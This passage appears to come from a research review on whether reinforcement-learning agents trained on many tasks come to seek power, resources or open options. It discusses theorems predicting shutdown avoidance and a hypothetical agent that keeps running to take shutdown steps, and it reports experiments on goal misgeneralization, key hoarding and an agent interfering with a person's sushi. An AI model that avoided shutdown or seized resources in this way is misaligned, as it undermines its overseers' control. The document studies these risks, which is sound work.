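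The definition also applies to training processes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the early learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward can make it train an agent that leaves. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and the developer sets rewards for holding a key, which is in the first room, and a sword, which is not. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the reward for the key must be higher than the reward for the sword. Swapping the two rewards then produces an agent that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and would therefore more often train agents that seek power.

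The result of the count depends on what the permutations rearrange. Suppose the player in the first room dies unless they press "down", one of five actions. A process that is retargetable over final outcomes will tend to press "down", because survival leads to many more outcomes. A process that is retargetable only over the immediate action will tend to press one of the other four and die. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful.

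In the four rooms, swapping the reward for L with the reward for X, Y or Z gives three permutations, so at least three times as many targets lead to the hub as to the door. But a policy that responds perfectly to every change of target has no fixed preference for the hub, because it goes there when the task requires it and through the door when the task is L. The toy policy has a 91% preference on a new task because it has not yet learned to respond to that task. Retargetability therefore describes how often a responsive agent would use a resource, while the argument from many tasks leads to an agent that pursues the resource regardless of the task.

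### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar derive their shutdown result by applying the theorem on n permutations. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's actions were the best available in every state it visited during training. For an agent that always found a coin at the end of a level, the set includes both goals that reward the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level.

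Rewards in states the agent never visited in training don't affect its behaviour there, so swapping them turns one compatible goal into another. Swapping the reward for shutdown with that of any of n revisitable states therefore always gives another compatible goal, which explains the fraction n/(n + 1). Leaving out ties, at least three-quarters of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown when n is 3, and at least 90% do when n is 9.

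Besides a high enough discount rate, an even draw from the compatible set and no way back to the states of training, the prediction needs these assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal, and the goal works like a reward function over states.
- The agent acts optimally for its goal in the new situation.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- Shutting down leads with certainty to a single final state.
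- Neither the new situation nor the shutdown state came up in training.

Several of these assumptions are less plausible when an agent is trained on many tasks. A goal that penalises every step, as a length penalty does, violates the assumption about negative rewards and can make stopping attractive. A varied mix of tasks also leaves fewer situations that are wholly unlike training. If the mix included tasks on which the agent should shut down when asked, the reward for shutdown would affect its training behaviour, and the exchange would no longer always give a compatible goal.

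The even draw is the hardest assumption to accept. In the toy policy, any behaviour on the fifth task fits the first four equally well, so an even draw would send the agent to the hub half the time. Gradient training sends it there 91% of the time, but with a different mix of tasks, the figure could just as easily fall below half.

### Reward and learned goals

Turner has come to doubt much of this approach. One of his objections is that reward is not the optimisation target. Turner and Tadepalli write in a footnote that reward changes the network and so affects how it behaves in new situations, but does not ensure that the agent will try to maximise reward there. If a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, and these may be about rubbish and bins and have nothing to do with reward.

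This is true of the toy policy. Reward determined how far each of its five numbers moved, but the finished policy contains no representation of reward and acts only on the numbers. The objection therefore applies to any theorem that assumes a trained agent maximises its training reward. It is a much weaker objection to the argument from many tasks, which requires only that training makes rewarded actions more likely.

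Turner noted that a broad set of tasks might reinforce a general line of thought, such as thinking about reward, more widely than any task-specific one. He added that training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities themselves. He has since said he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. He still doesn't expect reward to become a system's main aim spontaneously.

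Ngo objected more broadly, in an online exchange with Turner, that it is misguided to reason from optimal policies at all. For example, a human whose brain was optimal for reproduction would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but we can't infer from this how people actually behave. Ngo also suggested that a randomly initialised network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck before it could form anything like a goal. If training rarely produces planners, agents could do well on almost any reward function without developing convergent goals.

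Turner replied that an idealised model is a sensible place to start, as long as one then asks which differences from the real world matter. He later added a note saying that Ngo had been right, and that not listening had been a "serious error" that made his work far less useful. He has also called his two papers on power-seeking irrelevant counting arguments.

The number of goals that favour power cannot show which goal a network will learn, because training does not pick evenly among the functions that fit its data. For example, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. Nearly all the functions that fit those answers get most other sums wrong, so judging by a count, we would expect the network to be unable to add, but it learned to add anyway.

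Turner still defends a narrower use of the theorems. He thinks they are informative about an agent that plans with an internal utility function over its own model of the world, rather than about optimal policies for a training reward. This use fits the original thesis, which was about what a capable planner would do. Applying the theorems this way would still require knowing which internal goals training tends to produce, and the training tasks only partly determine those goals.

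### When means become ends

The argument from many tasks ends with an agent that values a resource for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small error of this kind can ruin an agent's performance. Their example has three states. In the common state the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. When it succeeds, the agent enters a middle state with a reward of −1, where it can stay indefinitely or move on to a goal state with a reward of M. From the goal state it returns to the common state.

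With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. Suppose the agent maximises a mistaken reward function that gives x for the middle state and is otherwise correct. Under this function, staying in the middle state earns x per step and cycling earns (20 + x)/17, so staying is better when x is above 1.25, a sixteenth of the reward for the goal. The agent then never reaches the goal again, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

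Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version. They mix the true reward with each state's value, which is the future reward the agent can expect from that state relative to the average. No matter how small value's share of the mixture is, the agent gets stuck in the middle state if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They find that an environment is vulnerable when the agent can visit the most rewarding states only rarely and can often visit some state that is useful but unrewarding in itself.

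Developers can make this mistake without noticing when they learn a reward function from people's choices. People often choose a step because of what it leads to, but standard methods can treat the choice as a sign that they like the step itself. In an earlier experiment with Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical agent whose real goal is to shut down. If its reward function rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent has a reason to keep running so it can take more of them.

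In these cases the mistake is in the reward function. In the argument from many tasks, the mistake arises in the network and the reward function can be correct, so training continues to correct the network. For example, an agent that lingers at the hub until time runs out scores 0 and becomes less likely to linger. This correction ends when training does. Resources often have the second of the two features, since an agent can renew its access or gather more information at almost any time, though a short episode limits how long it can do so.

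*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how a network might come to make such a mistake. If pursuing reward for some further purpose always leads to the same actions as pursuing it for its own sake, the part of the network that could distinguish the two goes unused in training and may deteriorate. The same could happen with a resource that helped on every training task. Tasks on which the resource was useless or got in the way would keep that part in use.

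## Experiments with small trained agents

Training corrects a useless habit only if some of the training tasks penalise it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to use a resource without including any such tasks. Ngo and colleagues cite this small experiment, which used keys and boxes.

### Keys and chests

The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the agent loses the key. It gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for the keys.

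The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key let the agent open one more chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although this earned no extra reward and delayed the remaining reward. Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour and show that the average return was much lower in the test mazes, but they don't report how many useless keys the agent collected.

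The training gave the agent little reason to be selective. The mazes contained no surplus keys, and the discount rate was 0.999, so even a detour of 20 steps would have reduced later rewards by only about 2%.

This experiment tests the last of the six conditions in the first section, that training turns a high average payoff into a general tendency. The keys also stayed useful until the agent reached a chest, as the fifth condition requires. But all the mazes had the same reward function, so the experiment doesn't show what averaging over many reward functions would do.

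The agent may also have learned something narrower than a tendency to gather resources. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent holds, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. It seems to have learned to move towards anything that looks like a key, which gives no reason to expect it to hoard a different resource.

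Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that an agent may not have a single learned goal. During training in CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they made the wall passable, the agent's value estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but its policy continued through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. They did not run a similar test on the agent that collected keys.

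### How many counterexamples remove a habit

Langosco and colleagues' agents made these mistakes even after training on 100,000 different levels. In CoinRun, the agent generally ignored a coin in the middle of the level and ran on to the end. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. Both changes put the coin away from the end in some training levels, which new arrangements of obstacles would not have done.

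Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) made the corresponding change for keys in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their version of the maze, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of levels with surplus keys from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained some agents without these levels and others only on them. They then tested every agent on levels with surplus keys.

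With standard training, the agents performed poorly on these levels until surplus keys appeared in about 10% of the training levels. Below that share, they did well when keys were scarce but pursued them too much when there were plenty. In a different maze, where the agent had to learn to seek the cheese rather than the dish it usually lay on, 1% was enough.

Rare counterexamples can fail to train away key hoarding because they have little effect on the average return. Suppose the return on each level lies between 0 and 1, and hoarding keys is harmless except on levels with a surplus. If those levels make up a share α of the training mix, hoarding lowers the average return by at most α. So if α ≤ ε, training that stops within ε of the best average return can still produce a hoarding agent. In these mazes the loss is also small on each level, because hoarding only slows the agent down and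 it can open at most three chests on either kind of level.

Ngo and colleagues suggested that habits which help nearly everywhere would survive a wider mix. For this agent, "nearly everywhere" meant more than about 90% of levels. That threshold should not carry over to other resources, because it depends on how much the habit reduces the reward where it is useless and how easily the agent can see that it has enough. Here the agent could see all the keys and chests from the start.

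Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried to remove the hoarding habit without changing the underlying mix of levels. Their alternative training methods choose levels with high regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's own. An agent that hoards keys has high regret on levels with surplus keys, so these methods should select those levels more often. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, their most flexible method was robust at every nonzero share of surplus-key levels.

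Developers can rarely calculate that figure for a real task. When the researchers replaced it with the best return the agent had ever achieved on the level, the same method did worse than standard training in the key maze. Chests are rare on the surplus levels, so the agent seldom does well there by chance, and the estimate missed much of the return the agent was losing.

### Goals learned one after another

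Developers often train a network on one set of tasks and then on another, so a habit learned in the first stage lasts only if it survives the second. Brown and Young studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using small mazes that contained a goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave −0.1.

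The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained eight copies of each agent further, each copy on a different object, which gave 108 agents in all. They tested each agent with every pair of 24 objects, some in colours or shapes that had never been goals, for a total of 276 test environments with 100 episodes in each. They also trained 190 agents with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

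The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score per agent. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

Agents kept their preferences from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If both goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger, but the agent learned less about what was new in the second goal. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to favour red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The weak preferences were therefore mostly new ones the agent had failed to learn, rather than old ones it had lost.

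Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the value of the goal until it reaches a target, and also raises the value of other objects according to their similarity to the goal:

value of object x = (1/τ) × similarity(x, goal) / similarity(goal, goal).

This version assumes that all values start at zero and that training continues until no error remains. The constant τ, which reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals, has a fitted value of about 0.70, so the target is about 1.43. With the fitted similarities, training on a red cross gives a value of 1.43 to red crosses, 0.90 to blue crosses and 0.35 to red rings. In this case, value therefore carries over more to objects of the same shape than to objects of the same colour.

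The same numbers explain the blocked preference. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60, mostly because it is red. The second stage therefore has to add only 0.83, compared with 1.43 for an untrained agent. The toy policy in the previous section behaved similarly. Its shared number contributed to every task, so the task numbers had to change less during training.

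The full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs. Accuracy was almost the same without information about the order of the two stages (87.1%), but fell to 77.3% without information about the first stage. These agents' preferences depended a good deal more on what they had trained on than on the order.

This study also tests whether training creates general tendencies, and it comes closer to varying the goals than the key maze did. Agents trained on goals with more colours and shapes pursued more kinds of object. However, the group with the fewest colours and shapes included all the agents trained for only one stage, so length of training may explain part of the difference.

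If resources behave like colours in this respect, a resource that is useful in successive stages should become more attractive with each stage. This is still a guess, because reaching one object never helped an agent reach another in the experiments. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one learning algorithm.

### Rewarding an agent for what it could do next

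None of these agents had to leave anything intact for a later task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave agents a reason to do so. They wanted an agent to avoid needless damage without a list of everything it must not damage. Breaking a vase matters, on their account, because somebody may later want the agent to put flowers in it. They therefore treat the current task as the first of two, with no reset in between, and add a reward for being able to do the second:

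r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i)Vᵢ\*(s).

Here F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, and Vᵢ\*(s) is the best expected return on that task from state s. Each future task rewards reaching one particular state, and Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal. If the agent needs N steps to reach the goal, the return is γᴺ. D(s) is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise. The constant β sets how much future tasks count, and they choose the largest value that still lets the agent do its current task.

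Like POWER, this extra reward averages the best achievable return over many possible tasks. It also resembles the bonus that Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli derived for agents that learn their task late, except that here the developers add it to the reward.

They tested the idea in four kinds of small grid:

- In the sushi grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person who will eat it. The agent can take the dish off the belt, though its own task has nothing to do with the dish.
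- In the vase grid, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal.
- In the box grid, the shortest path pushes a box into a corner for good, and a slightly longer one pushes it somewhere it can still be moved.
- In the coin grids, the agent has to collect coins and can trap boxes against walls to get there faster.

The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode at the end of training. The coin column is for the grid with two coins.

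| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, estimated by a network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the starting state worked only in the vase grid. In the box and coin grids, any way of doing the task makes the starting state unreachable. Once the agent has lost that reward, it has no reason to avoid further damage.

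The reward for future tasks prevented the damage, but it also led the agent to take the dish off the belt before the person could eat it, because eating it would make any future task involving the dish impossible. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive.

Their smallest example shows how easily it arises. An environment moves from a first state to a second and can never go back, unless the agent holds it in the first. The agent does better by holding it there whenever

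F(first) > (1 − γ) × F(second).

At γ = 0.99, the agent will prevent the change unless tasks that need the second state are at least 100 times as common as tasks that need the first. From the first state, it can still reach the second state a step later, so keeping both options open loses almost no reward.

To remove the incentive, they compare the agent with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. They run the baseline from the start of the episode for as many steps as the agent has taken, and call the resulting state s′. If the environment involves no chance, the value of future task i becomes

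min(Vᵢ\*(s), Vᵢ\*(s′)).

The agent then gets no credit for keeping a future task possible if doing nothing would have made it impossible. If the agent had done nothing, the person would have eaten the sushi, so the agent earns nothing by taking it. The vase would have stayed whole, so the agent still loses reward by breaking it.

Krakovna and colleagues' proof that this removes the incentive covers only environments without chance, and they don't settle how to choose the baseline. The baseline's starting point also matters. Suppose an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. If the baseline starts from the agent's latest state, a broken vase counts as the normal outcome once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close it. Starting the baseline from the beginning of the episode avoids this, because the baseline then never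 opens the door.

These experiments build in three of the six conditions: future rewards are spread evenly over states, the agent acts before it knows the next task, and nothing resets between tasks. The trained agents kept options open, and one left a person worse off by doing so. But the agents received the average over future tasks directly as a reward, and without that reward they broke the vase and left the sushi alone. The experiments therefore don't show that ordinary training on many tasks would have the same effect.

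### How the discount rate moves POWER around a maze

Harris and Suo (2022) studied the environment instead of the agent. They calculated the POWER of each cell in small mazes with uniform random rewards, which assumes that rewards fall evenly over outcomes, and tested the effect of the discount rate. They didn't test whether training produces a habit, because the policies were already optimal.

At a discount rate of 0.01, where rewards after the next step count for little, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. The formula n/(n + 1) from the section on theorems gives roughly the right values if n is the number of cells the agent can occupy next, including its present one. The results are about 0.80 for a junction of three paths, 0.75 for a corridor and 0.67 for a dead end.

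At a discount factor of 0.99, the highest POWER values were concentrated around a few cells near the middle of the maze. Two junctions had about the same POWER for the short-sighted agent, but the central one had more for the far-sighted agent. From the central junction, the agent could reach any cell within 7 steps, while from the other it needed at least 10 to reach the far corner.

A patient agent still wouldn't necessarily give up much to reach the centre. It can undo any step in such a maze, so by the bound in the section on episode length, its POWER even ten steps from the best cell is at most 0.1 lower than at that cell.

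Harris also studied two agents in a more complicated maze. Forbidding them to share a cell made the values they placed on positions more opposed when the agents were far-sighted and more aligned when they were short-sighted. One plausible reason is that far-sighted agents tend to want the same few central cells.

### Agents trained on very many tasks

The broadest task mixes in these experiments come from XLand, a simulated 3D world built by the AI company DeepMind. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained agents there on about 700,000 games in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A program generated the landscapes, and every player in each game had a goal built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. Each agent knew its own goal but not the other players'.

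The final agent earned at least some reward on every test task that a human could solve. It also showed habits that were useful for many goals. When it did not know how to reach its goal, it moved objects around until the result looked right. It sought out other players to see what they were doing, whatever its own goal was. If another player held an object relevant to its goal, the agent used a gadget that briefly removed that player from the world, whatever the player intended to do with it.

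Gathering information and gaining control of objects are the closest thing in XLand to convergent drives, because they help with many goals. But Stooke and colleagues describe these behaviors from watching the agent, and don't report how often it did them when they were useless, which would distinguish a habit from sensible play.

The agents did not become generally hostile to other players. In one test, an agent could use either of two spheres, but the other player needed one of them. Later versions of the agent more often chose the sphere that the other player didn't need, although this did not necessarily raise their return.

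The clearest evidence about keeping options open comes from some tests that the agent failed. It had to build a ramp across an inescapable chasm, but it fell in and stayed there. The agent had played hundreds of thousands of training games without learning to avoid irreversible steps, because no training world contained a place where it could get trapped and lose reward.

In another test, researchers changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. On 500 simple tasks, the agent did almost as well on the new goal as when they cleared its memory at the change. This shows that the agent could switch goals, but not that it had prepared for a switch. It had no reason to prepare, because it knew its goal throughout training.

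*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes a later agent, AdA, that had to discover some of the rules. In this version of XLand, bringing certain objects together makes them disappear or turn into others, and the game may hide which ones. The agent had one to six attempts at the same task in each episode. The world was reset after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory.

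On its first attempts, AdA tried different combinations of objects, some of which led to dead ends. Once it had found a solution, it repeated that solution more efficiently. More attempts raised its score on over 80% of the test tasks.

Because of resets, an agent that destroys an object it needs during this kind of exploration loses only the rest of that attempt and keeps what it has learned. These results fit the condition that a resource must stay useful until the reward depends on it. The agent learned to seek information, which lasted between attempts, unlike objects.

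AdA's exploration also seems to have depended on how many attempts it had. When it had only one, it scored as well as an agent trained entirely on single attempts. If it habitually sacrificed the first attempt for information, it should have scored lower.

The AdA team compared agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks with agents trained on a pool of 25 billion. The larger pool led to higher scores on new tasks, especially for the larger of two networks. The team measured only the score, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra tasks changed how much the agents explored, gathered or avoided dead ends.

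### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies how many different things the tasks reward and then measures how often agents gather a useless resource or keep a useless option open. Abdel Sadek and colleagues vary how often a resource is in surplus, but they use a single reward function. The two XLand pools contain many goals, but the comparison between them doesn't measure either behavior. Brown and Young vary the goals but include no resource.

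The missing experiment could use one maze with many rooms and a tool that opens most of them. Each task would reward reaching a different room. Researchers would train separate groups of agents on 4, 40 and 400 tasks. Every group would get the same total amount of training, and the tool would be useful on 75% of its tasks. Researchers would then test the agents on new tasks where the tool was useless and took a few extra steps to fetch, and count how often each agent fetched it anyway.

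The results of such experiments are hard to predict. In the toy policy from the previous section, the first gradient on the shared number is 1/8 for any number of tasks, as long as three-quarters of them favour the hub. With n tasks, the first gradient on each task's own number is 1/(4n). The shared number therefore starts out moving n/2 times as fast as each of the others, which is twice as fast with 4 tasks and 200 times as fast with 400. This suggests that more tasks would strengthen the habit, at least early in training. But if the network is given a description of each task, more tasks also provide more examples of when the tool is useless, which could weaken the habit.

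The experiment would need several variations to separate the conditions. Some agents should learn their task before choosing whether to fetch the tool, and others only afterwards. The tool should survive a reset for only some groups. Adding a useless object that looks like the tool would show whether agents had just learned to approach anything with that appearance, as the agent that chased pictures of keys seems to have done. Measuring caution about irreversible steps would also require training mazes with doors that lock behind the agent, since the XLand agents had no chance to learn about traps.

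## Reward-free exploration and skill discovery

The agents in the experiments above all trained on tasks specified in advance. Researchers also train agents without any task reward, so that they can learn quickly or act well when given a task later. This is the purest case of preparing for unknown tasks, so if not knowing the task were enough to teach an agent to keep its options open, that behavior should be easy to find here.

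Such pretraining can produce knowledge, a repertoire, and a habit, which are easily confused. Knowledge is information about what actions lead to, stored in a network or a set of records. A repertoire is a set of policies ready for use. A habit here means a tendency to move to states with many options and stay there. The argument from many tasks predicts this habit, but an agent can have plenty of knowledge and a large repertoire without it.

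An example by Turner and colleagues separates what an agent knows from where it is. An agent can go left to a junction with two final states, or right to a junction with three. Two of the states on the right each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number, so an agent that learns by trial and error will probably never find them. With uniform random rewards, the left junction is worth 2/3 to this agent and the right junction 1/2. The right junction is worth 3/4 to an agent that knows every action. Learning also raises the value of the starting position, from 1/2 for an agent that acts at random to 3/4 for one that knows how to reach three of the five final states and 5/6 for one that knows how to reach all five.

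### Exploring first and planning later

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes and records its states and actions, but gets no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act in the environment. It receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and has to compute a near-optimal policy for that reward from its records.

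For each state and each step of the episode, their algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and trains policies to get there. It then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, runs it, and records what happens. The algorithm therefore prepares for unknown tasks by training on many temporary ones.

The algorithm can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, because they hardly affect the return. It visits every other state, including dead ends, with a probability at least proportional to the highest probability any policy has of reaching it. In one of Jin and colleagues' illustrations, the agent can leave only the first state, and the algorithm still has to visit the others it can reach. In the four-room example, an explorer that kept its options open by staying out of L would fail, because the later task might reward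 L. Entering L does no lasting harm, since the next episode begins at the start.

Suppose there are S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and the final policy may fall short of the best return by at most ε. The table gives the number of exploration episodes, leaving out constants, most logarithms and smaller terms. The last row comes from *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) and applies to a fixed number N of later tasks.

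| Later tasks | Enough episodes | Episodes that no method can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function, available from the start | SAH²/ε² | SAH²/ε² |
| Any reward functions, given in full afterwards | S²AH⁵/ε² | S²AH²/ε² |
| N reward functions, seen only through samples | log(N) × SAH⁵/ε² | log(N) × SAH²/ε² |

Preparing for every possible reward function takes about S times as many episodes as learning one known task. Intuitively, this is because the environment has about S²A transition probabilities, and an arbitrary reward function could make any of them important.

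With a fixed number of tasks N, log N replaces the extra factor of S, the number of states. For 1,000 states and 100 tasks, that factor falls from 1,000 to about 5. Going from 100 tasks to a million at most triples the bound, whereas exploring separately for each task would multiply the number of episodes by 10,000. Most of what the agent needs to know about the environment is the same for all the tasks.

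In Zhang and colleagues' version of the problem, the agent sees only noisy samples of reward for the steps it recorded, not the reward functions, so no finite amount of exploration is enough for an unlimited number of tasks. Their algorithm ignores reward while it explores and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, including actions several steps ahead. For a single task, it has the same guarantee as the version of the algorithm that also uses reward.

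Both methods produce knowledge in the form of records. Once the records exist, the exploration policies are no longer needed, and the planner computes a new policy for each task. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) applies the same two phases to environments that a fixed set of features can describe, so the agent doesn't need a separate entry for every state.

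### Spreading visits evenly

Another approach is to reward a policy for spreading its visits over as many states as possible. If d(s) is the share of its visits that a policy makes to state s, counting later visits for less, the state entropy is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s).

This is zero if the agent is always in one state, and highest if it visits all states equally. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, build up a policy with high entropy in rounds:

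1. Estimate how often the current mixture of policies visits each state.
2. Set a temporary reward that is higher for states it visits less.
3. Find a nearly optimal policy for that reward.
4. Add this policy to the mixture with a small weight.

At the start of each episode, the agent picks one policy from the mixture and follows it throughout. Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture comes as close as desired to the highest possible entropy.

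In the four-room example, exploration can be measured by the entropy of the room where each episode ends. An agent that picks its first move at random ends in L half the time and in each other room a sixth of the time, for an entropy of 1.24. The maximum is log 4, or 1.39, which requires ending in each room a quarter of the time. The best explorer therefore goes to the hub in three episodes out of four, because three of the four rooms lie behind it. These visits don't show a preference for keeping options open, since the agent always goes on from the hub to one of the rooms.

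### Empowerment

Empowerment comes closest to rewarding the habit itself. It measures how much an agent's actions could influence what happens next. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives the one-step version:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that the action A provides about the next state S′, and p(a) is a probability distribution over actions. Versions with a longer horizon use sequences of n actions and the final state. If the environment is deterministic, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could reach. According to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), an agent that maximises empowerment goes where it can reach the most future states within a preset number of actions.

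The p(a) in the formula serves only to score a state. *Empowerment* (2013) notes that it does not describe how the agent behaves. The agent compares the scores and moves towards a state with a high score, but it doesn't have to use any of the options it finds there.

Suppose the agent in the four-room example can also wait at the start or in the hub. With one action, it can reach three states from the start (the start itself, L and the hub), four from the hub, and only L from L. The start, the hub and L score 1.58, 2 and 0 bits, so an agent that looks one step ahead goes to the hub and stays there. With two actions, it can reach all six states from the start but still only four from the hub, so an agent that looks two steps ahead stays at the start. Neither agent enters a room, so both earn 0 on all four tasks.

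Turner and colleagues prefer POWER partly because it uses the agent's discount rate instead of this arbitrary horizon. They describe an environment where a state's empowerment alternates as n switches between odd and even, so it never converges. They also point out that the usual version of empowerment depends only on the state after n steps. In one pair of environments, the agent can reach the same number of states at every n, so empowerment is equal. But POWER is higher in the second environment, because the agent can choose an early reward and a late reward independently there, while in the first it cannot get both.

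The two measures also grow differently as options are added. Each doubling of the number of reachable states adds one bit of empowerment, while POWER gains less from each successive doubling. With uniform random rewards, going from 10 states to 20 adds only about 0.04 to POWER. An empowerment maximiser therefore has a stronger reason than a POWER maximiser to keep collecting options it will rarely need.

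Maximizing empowerment also gives an agent a reason to collect options that no task uses. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that decides which parts of an environment respond to a person. The person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. If the robot lets seven irrelevant switches work but blocks the routes to the goals, the person's empowerment is 9 bits and they can never reach their goal. If it opens the routes and freezes the switches, empowerment falls to about 3.7 bits and the person always succeeds. This version of empowerment counts whole sequences of states, so it avoids Turner and colleagues' second criticism, but the useless arrangement still scores higher.

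Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each, where every outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with a score based on how attainable the goals were, so the two tend to agree when any outcome could be a goal. A training mix that rewards only a few outcomes is more like the room full of switches, and an agent that maximised empowerment would often pursue options that earn no reward in that mix.

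Empowerment is also hard to compute. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With four actions and a horizon of 10, there are about a million sequences. Practical versions therefore use short horizons or approximations. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) points out that empowerment depends only on the nearby future, whereas an optimal value function also accounts for distant goals.

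### Learning skills that an observer can tell apart

The best-known method for learning a repertoire is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks a skill number z at random, and the policy receives z as an input throughout. A second network, the discriminator, tries to work out z from the states the agent visits. The method maximises

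I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z).

On the right-hand side, H(Z) is the variety of skills, which stays fixed because the algorithm picks them with equal probability. H(Z | S) is the uncertainty about the skill once the state is known, so lowering it makes the skills easier to tell apart. H(A | S, Z) rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can, which pushes the skills into separate regions where random actions won't cause confusion. In practice, the agent earns a reward at each step of

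log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill, and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill.

Suppose DIAYN learns four skills in the four-room example, one for each room. In any of the rooms, the discriminator can assign the correct skill a probability of 1, so the reward is log 4, or 1.39 per step. At the start, all four skills are equally likely, and the reward is 0. In the hub, only three are possible, and the reward is log(4/3), or 0.29. The hub has the most options one step away, but a skill that stayed there would earn less than one that used an option and moved on.

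Eysenbach and colleagues point out that DIAYN can be seen as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills. The agent starts from the same place every time and learns to do more from there, which differs from the habit described above of moving to a state with a higher score.

The skills can still have some behavior in common. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. The skills learned to leave the hallway, although they could not be told apart there and earned no reward on the way out. Reaching the room was useful for every skill, much as crossing the corridor was useful for many tasks in Teh and colleagues' two-room grid.

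On simulated robots, DIAYN learned to run, hop, walk along curves and do flips, without any reward for doing so. It also learned to fall over in several ways, since an observer can easily distinguish a fall from a run. Given a task, Eysenbach and colleagues took the skill that scored best on it and trained it further. On three simulated robots, this was faster than training from scratch, not counting the pretraining.

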